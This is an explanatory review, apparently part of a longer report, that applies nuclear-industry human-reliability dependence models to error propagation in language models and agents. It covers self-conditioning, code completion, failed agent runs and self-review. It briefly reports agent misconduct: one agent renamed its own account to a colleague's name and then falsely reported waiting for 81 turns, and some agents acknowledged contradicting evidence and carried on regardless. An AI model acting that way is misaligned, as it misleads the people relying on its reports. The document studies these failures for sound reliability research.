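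This result shows that small changes in word choice affect whether later claims are true, which the pair counts can't show. It doesn't establish that the earlier false claim caused the later ones, because that claim stayed in the context throughout, and the larger model's preferences could have steered the smaller one away from errors it would have made anyway. Measuring the effect of the false claim itself would require an experiment that replaces it with a true one.

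## Error rates after errors in long multi-turn tasks

Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of earlier errors in a running-sum task. They replaced the model's whole history of answers with an artificial one and chose how many of the answers in it were wrong.

The models came from the Qwen3 and Google Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. In each turn, the model received one word and reported the new total without writing out its reasoning. Turn accuracy, like step accuracy, is scored regardless of whether the previous total was right. Otherwise, one error would make almost every later total wrong, and the turns would look almost completely dependent whatever the model did.

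All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. The decline could be due to the longer context, the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it, or both.

### A history without errors

The artificial histories separate these causes. If every earlier answer is correct, the model has no mistakes to imitate, so a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the context. If the experimenters then make some of those answers wrong and keep the length the same, any further drop must come from the errors.

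Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, and that it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. They call this further decline self-conditioning. They propose that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

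Self-conditioning can begin only after a model has made errors. In Serval's 400-step record-keeping task, which left the model's real answers in its history, Qwen3-8B had to copy a code and add two numbers at most steps. It got fewer than 1% of these steps wrong. On one of the two test machines, the error rate after step 200 was 1.3 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 0.82 to 2.3, so there may have been no increase. A history with so few mistakes is close to Sinha and colleagues' error-free condition. Their results for histories with many errors therefore describe a model that is already doing badly, and a reliable model may seldom be in that situation.

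### Why the results don't give a dependence weight

Sinha and colleagues plot the turn-100 accuracies as curves and don't list the values, so an invented model will have to illustrate the conversion. Suppose its accuracy at turn 100 is 95% after an error-free history and 45% after a history in which all 99 answers are wrong. Its error probability has risen from 5% to 55%. The snowballing formula then gives

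a = (0.55 - 0.05) / (1 - 0.05) = 0.53,

which is slightly above THERP's high level.

This calculation assumes that only the error at turn 99 matters, but the same rise would occur if each of the 99 wrong answers added about half a percentage point to the error probability. The weight for a single error would then be about 0.005, a hundredth of the first estimate and a tenth of THERP's weight for low dependence.

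When an intermediate share of earlier answers is wrong, the average error rate may not distinguish the two accounts. For example, if half are wrong, in random positions, both accounts predict an average error rate of 30% at turn 100. Sorting the individual runs by whether the answer at turn 99 was wrong would distinguish them. If only the last answer matters, the error rate at turn 100 is 55% after a wrong answer and 5% after a right one. If the share of errors in the whole history matters, the rate is about 30% either way.

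In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) used tasks with only one correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices, so that a program could score every element. They altered elements of the answers and measured the accuracy of what followed. Accuracy depended more on the correctness of the whole answer so far than on the correctness of its most recent part. Length had a separate, limited effect. These results support Sinha and colleagues' distinction between length and past errors, but they are evidence against a model in which each step depends only on the one before.

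*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this kind of influence, though without fitting it to data. The error probability at each step is a base rate q plus a coefficient c times the sum of the error probabilities at all earlier steps. At step t it is therefore approximately

q(1 + c)^(t - 1).

With q = 1% and c = 0.02, the error rate rises to 2.6% at step 50 and 7.1% at step 100, and a 100-step run contains about three errors on average instead of one. In the pure snowballing model, the error rate levels off after a few steps unless a is close to 1. A single weight fitted to the early steps of a run would therefore underestimate the number of later errors.

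### Large ratios in code completion

Researchers had seen models repeat errors from their context before this experiment. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked models to write the bodies of 100,000 functions from public code repositories, given the preceding code. A checking program then looked for common errors without running the code. The researchers compared how often a model made each type of error when the supplied code did and didn't contain the same type.

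The table gives their results for a model with 2 billion parameters. The last column is the difference between the two error rates, which is the weight in THERP's model.

| Error in the completed code | Rate without this error in the context | Rate with this error in the context | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a name that nothing defines | 3.4% | 26.3% | 7.8 | 0.23 |
| Creating a variable and never using it | 1.7% | 14.1% | 8.5 | 0.12 |
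| Marking text as a template with nothing to fill in | 0.10% | 20.6% | 216 | 0.21 |
| Redefining something before using it | 0.12% | 2.4% | 21 | 0.02 |
| Using a local variable before giving it a value | 0.06% | 7.0% | 109 | 0.07 |

The ratios run from about 8 to more than 200, but all the weights are well below THERP's high level of 0.5. As with the relative risks for Qwen3's claims, a rare error can have a large ratio and a small weight. Undefined names have the smallest ratio but the largest weight. Redefinition errors are 21 times as common when the context contains one, but their weight is less than half that of low dependence.

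The ratio of 109 is also less reliable than it looks, because the published percentages imply that only about 10 of the 100,000 supplied contexts contained that error, although the model completed each context ten times.

Ding and colleagues didn't plant these errors, which were already in the files. Something else about a file, such as an unusual way of importing code, could make both the programmer and the model more likely to leave a name undefined. The weights would then include the effect of a common cause. Of the completions with an undefined name, 74% followed code without one, so in most of these cases the model had no earlier undefined name to copy.

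### Larger models

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, larger models completed more turns before their first mistake. But large models without a reasoning phase still showed self-conditioning, becoming less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues report that this effect increases with model size.

How much more accuracy a larger model loses after errors depends on the measure, as with the false claims in Qwen3's written answers. Suppose errors in the history reduce a small model's accuracy from 80% to 40% and a large model's from 98% to 49%. The large model loses more percentage points, 49 against 40, but only because it starts higher. Both models lose half of their accuracy, so the snowballing formula gives 0.5 for each.

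### Models that think before answering

Sinha and colleagues then repeated the test with the Qwen3 models' thinking mode turned on, so each model wrote out its reasoning before giving a total. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. The weight for these models with thinking on is therefore close to zero on this task, however the experiment is interpreted.

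Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct results, makes it less inclined to continue the pattern in its context. The other is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each new turn more independently. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer back to earlier turns.

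Ordinary step-by-step prompting didn't have the same benefit. Gemma3 models stopped reasoning if their history contained only final answers, so the experimenters kept the earlier reasoning in the history and generated flawed versions of it. The models still self-conditioned. This result fits both explanations, because Gemma3 differed from the thinking Qwen3 models in both its training and the contents of its history. Testing Qwen3 in thinking mode with its earlier reasoning left in the context would help distinguish the two explanations.

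The reasoning itself also seems to matter. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave models identical histories and varied only what they wrote before their next command. Qwen3-8B broke a rule about the current state in 49% of its attempts without reasoning and in 6% with its own reasoning. The same amount of filler text didn't produce this improvement, and an accurate table of the current state reduced the rate only to 32%. The experiment doesn't vary the errors in the history, so it doesn't measure self-conditioning. But it suggests that reasoning helps because the model works out the current state again, which would make it rely less on the pattern of its earlier answers.

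A lower error rate could come from fewer first errors, better recovery or both. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that the cause varies by task. On two tests that include images, thinking models made logical errors in 32% to 45% of their solutions, compared with 53% to 55% for ordinary models, while both recovered at similar rates. On a set of visual puzzles, thinking models recovered two to three times as often. On a test of logical reading, ordinary models recovered more often. In THERP's terms, thinking sometimes lowers p and sometimes lowers a, so an analyst can't assume it lowers both.

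### Reasoning models given a failed attempt

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that even reasoning models can perform worse when their context contains errors. They gave 11 such models problems in mathematics, science and programming, either alone or with one or two incorrect solutions to the same problem. They told the models to check each solution before writing a new one. The incorrect solutions typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, although the strongest models lost much less.

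The table converts their results for 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, using the snowballing formula.

| Model | Error rate with no earlier attempt | Error rate after one wrong attempt | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 10% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 18% | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33% | 45% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 69% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 80% | 0.56 |
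| GPT-OSS-20B | 48% | 81% | 0.64 |

The small weights are uncertain because there are so few problems. GPT-5's error rate hardly changed on the 2024 AIME problems and fell slightly on problems from another competition. The problems are also harder than average, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those that their reference models solved sometimes but not always. A "step" here is a whole attempt at a problem, so these weights don't apply to consecutive steps within one attempt.

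Cheng and colleagues also use a different baseline from that of a replacement experiment. They compare a wrong attempt with no attempt, but the weight should be based on a comparison between a wrong attempt and a correct one. Substituting a correct attempt would create another problem, because the model could copy the answer.

A second wrong attempt often lowered accuracy further. On 569 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 71% with no earlier attempt to 41% after one wrong attempt and 22% after two. If only the most recent failure mattered, accuracy would have been the same after two wrong attempts as after one. Samanta and Mitra's formula, in which each further failure removes the same fraction of the remaining accuracy, predicts 23% after two. The other seven models tested on these questions also lost accuracy after the second wrong attempt, but less than the formula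 predicts.

Labeling the attempt as wrong didn't restore accuracy on most of the tests. In an arithmetic puzzle where the structure of solutions can be compared exactly, the models' new solutions were also closer to the wrong attempt than solutions they wrote without seeing it. The models therefore seem to reuse part of an approach even after being warned that it was wrong.

These results don't necessarily contradict Sinha and colleagues' finding about thinking. The histories in their experiments contained short, wrong totals from earlier turns, and each new turn was an easy sum. Cheng and colleagues gave the model a detailed but wrong argument about the same problem it had to solve. Thinking may protect a model more from a record of poor performance than from a plausible mistake in reasoning.

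### Trimming the history

If errors in the context cause more errors, removing old turns should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Gemma3 12B with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns. The model stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. But a smaller window also shortens the context, so unlike the artificial histories, this test doesn't separate the effect of past errors from the effect of context length. A sliding window also suits the running sum unusually well, because the model needs only its latest total and the dictionary. It may hurt an agent that needs an instruction or a decision from 50 turns ago.

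*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) similarly argues for clearing the context before an agent retries a failed task. If attempts were independent, an agent would be expected to solve 98.6% of a standard set of software-repair tasks within three tries, but the actual figure was 81.2%. Yang's model explains the gap if a failed attempt makes errors 7.1 times as likely at each step of the next attempt. With a base error rate of 1% per step, this increase would correspond to a dependence weight of about 0.06, close to THERP's low dependence level.

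Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same gap. The prediction that assumes independence implies that a first attempt succeeds about 76% of the time. If the agent could never solve 19% of the tasks and solved each of the others 93% of the time, its attempts would give almost exactly these results even if no attempt affected the next. The success rates alone therefore don't show that clearing the context would help.

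*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. After a failed tool call and its error message entered the context, the probability of choosing the same call again, out of four options, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase occurred because the models could copy the wording of the failed call. But deleting the failed attempt led to more exact repeats than any other way of handling it, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the failure. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Much larger models may behave differently, and choosing tokens with some randomness would make exact repeats less common.

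An agent's mistakes can also remain outside its context, in a file or database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value in a planning task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from 319 such points. With the history unchanged, they got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong value in place, accuracy fell to 44%. A truthful note about the mistake raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

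In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the text, so correcting the history also corrects the total. Sinha and colleagues' results therefore apply most directly to work that a model does entirely in its context. When an agent changes files or accounts, someone has to repair the mistake there or leave a record of it.

### Repeated mistakes in agent tasks

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from ALFWorld (simulated household chores), GAIA (research questions) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 20% in GAIA and 33% in WebShop resembled self-conditioning. Typical cases include an agent that keeps rewording the same unsuccessful search.

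These shares don't estimate dependence, because the collections contained only failed runs and nobody replaced the earlier mistakes to see whether the agent would then have succeeded. An agent might repeat a search because its earlier searches are in its context, or because it can't generate a better one. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging which steps are correct is subjective in such tasks, and they offer their artificial task to avoid this problem.

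How errors are counted can change the estimated dependence, as in a run described by Wang and colleagues. An agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An analyst could count this as one bad decision with lasting effects or as more than 80 consecutive errors. Under the second count, dependence would appear nearly complete, even though the agent made no new decision during most of those turns.

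Experience with one type of error may sometimes help an agent recover from that type again. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but 47.5% of errors of a different type. The agents may have reused what they learned from the first recovery. But the types of error an agent has already overcome are also likely to be easier, so a fair test would compare the same error with and without the earlier recovery in the context.

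## Wrong values carried forward from step to step

The agent that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply from Alex Turner went wrong early, and its later turns followed from that. A running sum has the same pattern in a form that is easier to count. Here the model makes one slip, at step 3, where it adds 5 to 19 and writes 26:

| Step | Number to add | True total | Model's total | Is the total right? | Is the update right? |
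|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 19 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 24 | 26 | No | No |
| 4 | 9 | 33 | 35 | No | Yes |
| 5 | -4 | 29 | 31 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 20 | 49 | 51 | No | Yes |

Step 3 is a fresh error. The totals at steps 4 to 6 are inherited errors, correct updates of a wrong earlier value.

An analyst who compares each total with the true one will find complete dependence, unless a second slip happens to cancel the first. If the analyst scores the updates instead, the only failure is at step 3. The analyst will then find zero dependence if, over many such runs, updates fail no more often after a slip than after a success.

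The two scoring rules also give very different error rates. If 1% of updates in a 50-step sum fail independently, about 22% of the running totals will be wrong. The chance of a run with no errors is 61% under either rule, because the first wrong total always comes from a new error.

Inheritance can produce THERP's formula for P(F|F). Suppose the next step uses the previous result with probability c and otherwise starts from sound information. After a failure, it fails with probability c + (1 - c)p, so the dependence weight a equals c. A procedure in which half the steps use the previous result would appear to have high dependence, even if the model's slips were independent. The match does not extend to P(F|S), which stays at p, as in the pure snowballing model, because a correct value doesn't protect the next step from a fresh error.

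### Replaying a single slip

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, separated the two kinds of error by having OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The procedure takes 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic exactly, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next.

When a run went wrong, its first error was inserted into a correct MD5 program, which then ran to the end. The result is the hash that this error alone would produce. If that hash matches the model's answer, the first error explains the whole failure.

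In failed runs, the model passed a wrong number to a tool, and the numbers stayed wrong to the end. The model most often introduced a new error when rearranging the four numbers between rounds. With one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those fingerprints were correct. Another 71 runs, including some abandoned during development, never produced one.

Seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48. Each round needs three calls, so each jump left out 24 calls. An analyst who marked every missing call as a separate failure would find strong dependence between the failures, although the model had lost its place only once per jump.

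### Three components of one task

Serval's 400-step record-keeping task lets researchers compare different kinds of step within a single trajectory. Each message contained a record with a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random token. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, had to reply with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

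Serval scored the counter, local processing (the code and the sum) and duplicate recognition separately. The counter needs the previous count, local processing needs only the current record, and duplicate recognition needs all the earlier codes.

There were 20 runs on each of two machines. In another condition, Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record.

| | No extra text | Irrelevant text before each record |
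|---|---|---|
| Wrong counter, first machine | 0 of 8,000 | 5,479 of 8,000 |
| Wrong counter, second machine | 0 of 8,000 | 5,072 of 8,000 |
| Wrong code or sum, first machine | 53 of 7,560 | 51 of 7,591 |
| Wrong code or sum, second machine | 58 of 7,543 | 44 of 7,584 |

With the irrelevant text, the counter went wrong in every run and rarely recovered. On the second machine, the risk of a first counter error was about 0.7% per step. If that risk were constant and no wrong counter ever recovered, about 67% of the counts would be wrong. The actual share was 63%, so dependence between successive counts was close to complete.

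Local processing hardly changed, even though most lines now contained a wrong count. An error in one component therefore had little or no effect on the other, although the results for the first machine are compatible with an increase in local errors of up to about 60%. A wrong sum also can't be carried forward here, because the next record supplies two new numbers.

A single dependence level for whole lines would hide this difference. If a line fails when any part of it is wrong, the counter makes the lines look almost completely dependent, even though more than 99% of the codes and sums are right. Similarly, Serval's first scoring program gave each line only one error label, and a wrong counter took priority over a wrong sum. On the second machine, this hid half of the local errors in the runs with irrelevant text.

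The same remedy can also help one component and harm another. When Serval listed the codes seen so far before each record, duplicate-recognition errors on the second machine fell to about a quarter of their usual rate. But the counter, which had made no errors without the list, failed in all 20 runs.

### Adding 10 to the counter

Serval then tested directly whether the model would carry a wrong count forward. At some step from 100 onward, Serval changed the count in the model's latest answer to the true value plus 10, left the rest of the history unchanged, and continued the run to step 200.

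In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. The model had kept adding 1 for each record, so there was complete dependence between steps when measured by value, but no sign of dependence when measured by update.

In a second set of runs, a short reminder of the last correct count came before each later message. All 20 runs returned to the true count, usually at the next step and always within two. The reminder is an additional cue in SPAR-H terms, and here it almost eliminated the dependence. However, it came from the experimenter's exact count, and an agent on a real task may not have one.

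This is strong evidence that the model's count depends on the value in its history, because Serval changed only that value. It doesn't show how the model uses the value. The model may apply a rule of adding 1, continue a visible pattern or treat its last answer as authoritative. The task also told it to keep a running count, so carrying the value forward was a reasonable way to follow instructions.

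A final experiment combined the reminder with the irrelevant text, over 200 steps:

| Added before each record | Runs with a counter error |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral sentence as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and the correct count | 0 of 20 |

Giving the reminder only once, just after the first error, was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that made an error, five never returned to the true count and one did so only briefly. Four recovered and stayed correct, four recovered and later failed again, and one had too few steps left to judge. The later failures may have been new errors, since the irrelevant text still appeared at every step.

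Serval's counter is unusually simple, and other values may behave differently. Sinha and colleagues' running sum went wrong without any added text.

### Why duplicate errors rose late in the run

Duplicate recognition did get worse as the runs went on, partly because only late steps can contain repeats from 150 or 300 steps before. The model also became more likely to report duplicates that didn't exist. On the first machine, it did this once in 3,860 new records before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterward.

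Self-conditioning could cause such a rise, but so could a longer context or more old codes to confuse with new ones. All three change together as the run progresses.

Serval therefore also compared error rates using only steps that came before the run's first error of any kind. The history at these steps contained no mistakes, yet the error rate in recognizing duplicates still rose after step 200, from 0.11% to 1.3% on the first machine and from 0.08% to 1.2% on the second. Earlier errors can't explain that increase, though its size is uncertain because there were only five late errors on each machine. Earlier errors could still have added to the rise in the other runs.

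### Finding where an agent's error began

In the running sum, each total depends on the one just before it, but an agent's steps often depend on steps further back. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the cause of a failed run, illustrates this with a question about film rankings. One agent retrieves a table at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. The method draws these links as a graph, 12 → 16 → 19, and traces the failure to the comparison at step 16.

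If steps 17 and 18 were correct, an analyst who looked only at neighboring steps would record two isolated failures, at steps 16 and 19. Step 19 failed because it used the wrong value from step 16, but under THERP's chain, steps 16 to 19 would count as evidence against dependence.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels the links between suspicious steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, correct it, repeat it, be unrelated to it or introduce a new error. If a step only builds on a wrong result, the method attributes the error to the step that produced that result. It then checks whether correcting that earlier step would have led to the right final answer.

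The method was tested on Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents in which people have marked the decisive step. It found that step in 46% of the runs by automatically assembled teams and 29% of those by a hand-built system, compared with 37% and 17% for the best rival methods. Software that misses the decisive step this often can't yet provide reliable counts of new and inherited errors.

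### How often one wrong step follows another

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They had labels for every step in the first two areas. A step counted as an error if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path to a solution.

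The table converts their results to dependence weights.

| Tasks | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step | Ratio | Weight in THERP's model | Weight in the snowballing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 13.7 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 10.9 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The first row is between THERP's moderate and high dependence levels, and the second is slightly above high. As in code completion, a larger ratio doesn't mean a larger weight.

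These weights probably overstate how much one error causes the next, because they combine many models and tasks. The computer-use runs averaged 31 steps. With a 5.3% error rate after each correct step, about 18% of runs of that length would contain no wrong step, or perhaps a little over a third given how widely run lengths varied. But 55% of the runs contained none. Errors were therefore concentrated in certain runs, so differences in task difficulty or model ability probably account for part of these weights.

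Rahman and colleagues also had a language model classify each mistake as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. The fresh share fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Inheritance would produce this decline, since later steps have more earlier mistakes that can affect them. A second model's labels matched the first's only moderately well but showed a similar decline.

The published figures are consistent with a wide range of dependence among fresh errors. About 45% of all mistakes were fresh, and about 45% came directly after a correct step. If these were the same mistakes, every error that directly followed another was inherited, and fresh errors showed no tendency to follow errors. If fresh errors were instead equally common in both positions, their weight in computer use would be about 0.24. Sorting the fresh errors by the outcome of the previous step would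 show how dependent they are, and the labels needed for this already exist.

### The delay before an error becomes visible

An inherited error can remain hidden because each step looks reasonable given the one before. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long errors stayed hidden in 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. The runs covered 89 tasks, seven models and three agent programs. A language model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels.

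They marked three points in each run. The error that determined the eventual failure came at a median of step 7. The point after which the agent never recovered came around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The median gap within a single run was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap, so agents typically had fewer than five steps in which to recover. A minority of runs with long gaps accounts for the five-step figure.

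In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the lack of output as success. It then built a whole website in the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. An analyst who scored each page by its content might find no errors between those two steps, while one who scored the state of the project would mark every page as a failure.

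The choice affects how long errors appear to last. Rahman and colleagues' labels judge each decision on the evidence then available, and their conditional error rates imply that an unbroken run of wrong steps averages about 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. In the website example, the project itself was wrong for more than 20 steps. For the same reason, the last step looks correct in 71% of failed runs in software engineering and 88% in computer use.

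Many decisive errors were also misunderstandings of the kind that Whaley and Kelly expected to cause further failures. Zhao and colleagues attributed 31% of the decisive errors to a false premise, an assumption about the task or environment that the agent never checked. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent later noticed that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps fixing the wrong problem.

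Zhao and colleagues chose the decisive errors in hindsight from failed runs, so the early median doesn't mean that an early error usually ruins a run. Among successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error.

Wang and colleagues found similar delays in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 5.5 steps later, or 67% of the run's length. They placed the error's origin before the step that human labelers had called decisive in 37 of these runs, at the same step in 40 and later in 11. Often the decisive step acted on a wrong assumption already in a plan. A language model did all the annotation, so individual origins are less certain than the overall pattern.

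In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of them. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on regardless. A cue in the context therefore doesn't guarantee that dependence will fall. Serval's counter was different because the reminder contained the value the model needed.

Lee concludes that agents drift away from a workable approach gradually, not through a single early mistake. In the tool-use data described earlier, Lee compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. Halfway through, the two groups had used the usual tools to about the same extent. A difference appeared only at the 75% point and was larger by the end. The timing of an agent's first unusual tool call also didn't predict whether the agent would succeed.

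But this measure records only which tools an agent uses. The agent that built its website in the wrong directory could have used all the usual tools, so the measure might have missed its error at step 2. The studies of early origins have the opposite weakness, because annotators who look for one responsible step will tend to find one. Rahman and colleagues allowed for failures without a decisive mistake, and 43% of their failed runs fell into that group.

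## Dependence between a step and the check on it

A check can catch a wrong value before later steps use it, but whatever led to the error may also make the check more likely to miss it. THERP therefore doesn't treat a second person's check of the first person's work as an independent safeguard.

### Checkers in nuclear plants

Swain and Guttmann gave little or no credit to people who check their own work. For a second person, they estimated these chances of missing an error:

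| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.20 |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on check that involves a measurement | 0.01 |
| Second checker, after a first one has missed the error | 0.5 |
| Partner who reads out the instructions and also checks the work | 0.5 |

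Swain and Guttmann had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they relied on their experience in weapons production and on studies of industrial inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects.

Swain and Guttmann thought that checkers miss errors largely because of what they expect. A checker who trusts the operator expects correct work and can overlook a visible error, while a supervisor watching a novice expects mistakes and takes more care. The first four estimates seem to include this effect already, so applying a dependence level to them would probably count it twice. The two values of 0.5 come from THERP's high level.

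Adding checkers helps less and less. In one experiment, inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of defects on the first inspection and about 15% more on each of the next two. If the inspections had been independent, the second would have found another 25%. The shortfall corresponds to a dependence weight of about 0.4 between the first two inspections. Swain and Guttmann expected worse results in a power plant, where later checkers might see the job as make-work. They advised analysts to give no credit for more than two checkers on a routine task.

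A procedure can also require a check that people don't actually perform. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a part and watch the meter while an assembler applied it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the value, and the assembler watched the inspector rather than the meter until the inspector said the torque was fine. An analyst who assumed that this check caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the joint failure probability by a factor of ten.

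### How many errors remain

Suppose a language model gets 5% of steps wrong and an independent check would miss 13% of those errors. The 13% is illustrative. THERP's formula gives the miss rate at each dependence level, and multiplying that rate by 5% gives the share of steps still wrong after the check.

| Dependence between step and check | Errors missed | Steps still wrong | Chance that 20 steps are all right |
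|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 13% | 0.65% | 88% |
| Low | 17% | 0.87% | 84% |
| Moderate | 25% | 1.3% | 77% |
| High | 57% | 2.8% | 56% |
| Complete | 100% | 5% | 36% |

The last column assumes that each step, together with its check, is independent of the others.

Under high dependence, a more careful check of the same kind hardly helps. Cutting the basic miss rate from 13% to 1% lowers the share of steps left wrong only from 2.8% to 2.5%. Reducing the dependence to moderate, with the miss rate still at 13%, would lower it to 1.3%.

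The table also assumes that the model fixes every error the check finds and never makes a correct step wrong. If an independent check missed 13% of errors but the model repaired only half of those the check found, 2.8% of steps would still be wrong, the same as under high dependence. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that on one multiple-choice test, models revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their errors. But even with guidance based on the true answers, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17% of their wrong answers, less than the 33% that random guessing would have corrected.

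### A model reviewing its own work

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat their own errors differently from other people's. The same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as 1 minus the ratio of the success rate when the error is in the model's answer to the success rate when it is in the user's message.

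This is the same as Yang and Park's formula, with the miss rate for the user's errors as the baseline. Suppose a model corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 40% of its own. The blind spot is 1 - 0.40/0.80, or 0.5. The miss rates are 20% for the user's errors and 60% for the model's own, so the weight is (0.60 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.20), which is also 0.5.

The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.65, which is above THERP's high dependence level. For Claude Sonnet 4, the blind spot was 0.41. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, which implies a weight of about 0.07. The models could evidently detect many of these errors but didn't check for them without the prompt.

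The user's error came with a new turn, which prompted the model to respond to it, while the model's own error came in the middle of an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of who made the error. A deliberate review also gives the model a new turn, so it may have less dependence than the 0.65 suggests.

Most of these errors were planted, however. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4% to 11% of these. Planted errors are probably easier to spot because the model often knows the right answer.

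Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and then looked for 150 errors planted in them. It found 28% of the errors in a first review in the original session, 23% in a second review in that session, and 27% in a new session that contained only the finished work. On a score that also counts false alarms, the fresh review was significantly better than the second same-session review, but not significantly better than the first.

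This is a weak test of whether models overlook their own mistakes. As Song explains in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the errors were planted in separate sessions, so the original conversation didn't contain the reasoning behind them.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors. Six fairly small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

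Some of this was general leniency, so the researchers also had every model judge wrong answers from all six models without knowing which had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. These odds ratios correspond to the factor L in Easterling's alternative to the THERP formulas. If a model accepted half of the other models' wrong answers, it would accept 70% to 90% of its own, which gives weights of about 0.4 to 0.8.

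When the models answered the question again without seeing their wrong first answer, 79% of the new answers still repeated the error or were compatible with it. A fresh context removes the influence of the earlier text, but the model still has the same difficulty reading the image.

Sinha and colleagues tried a simpler form of self-checking in their running-sum task. On each turn, they told the model to verify its previous total and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models in thinking mode hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

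### Why repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer

Another way to check a model is majority voting, which means asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Sinha and colleagues tested this with Gemma3 12B, using enough samples to match the total length of one answer with step-by-step reasoning. Voting improved results only marginally, much less than the reasoning did.

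Voting removes errors that vary from one sample to the next, but not an error that the model makes most of the time. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time on nine-tenths of its steps. On the remaining tenth, it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40%. Voting will usually choose the wrong answer on that tenth.

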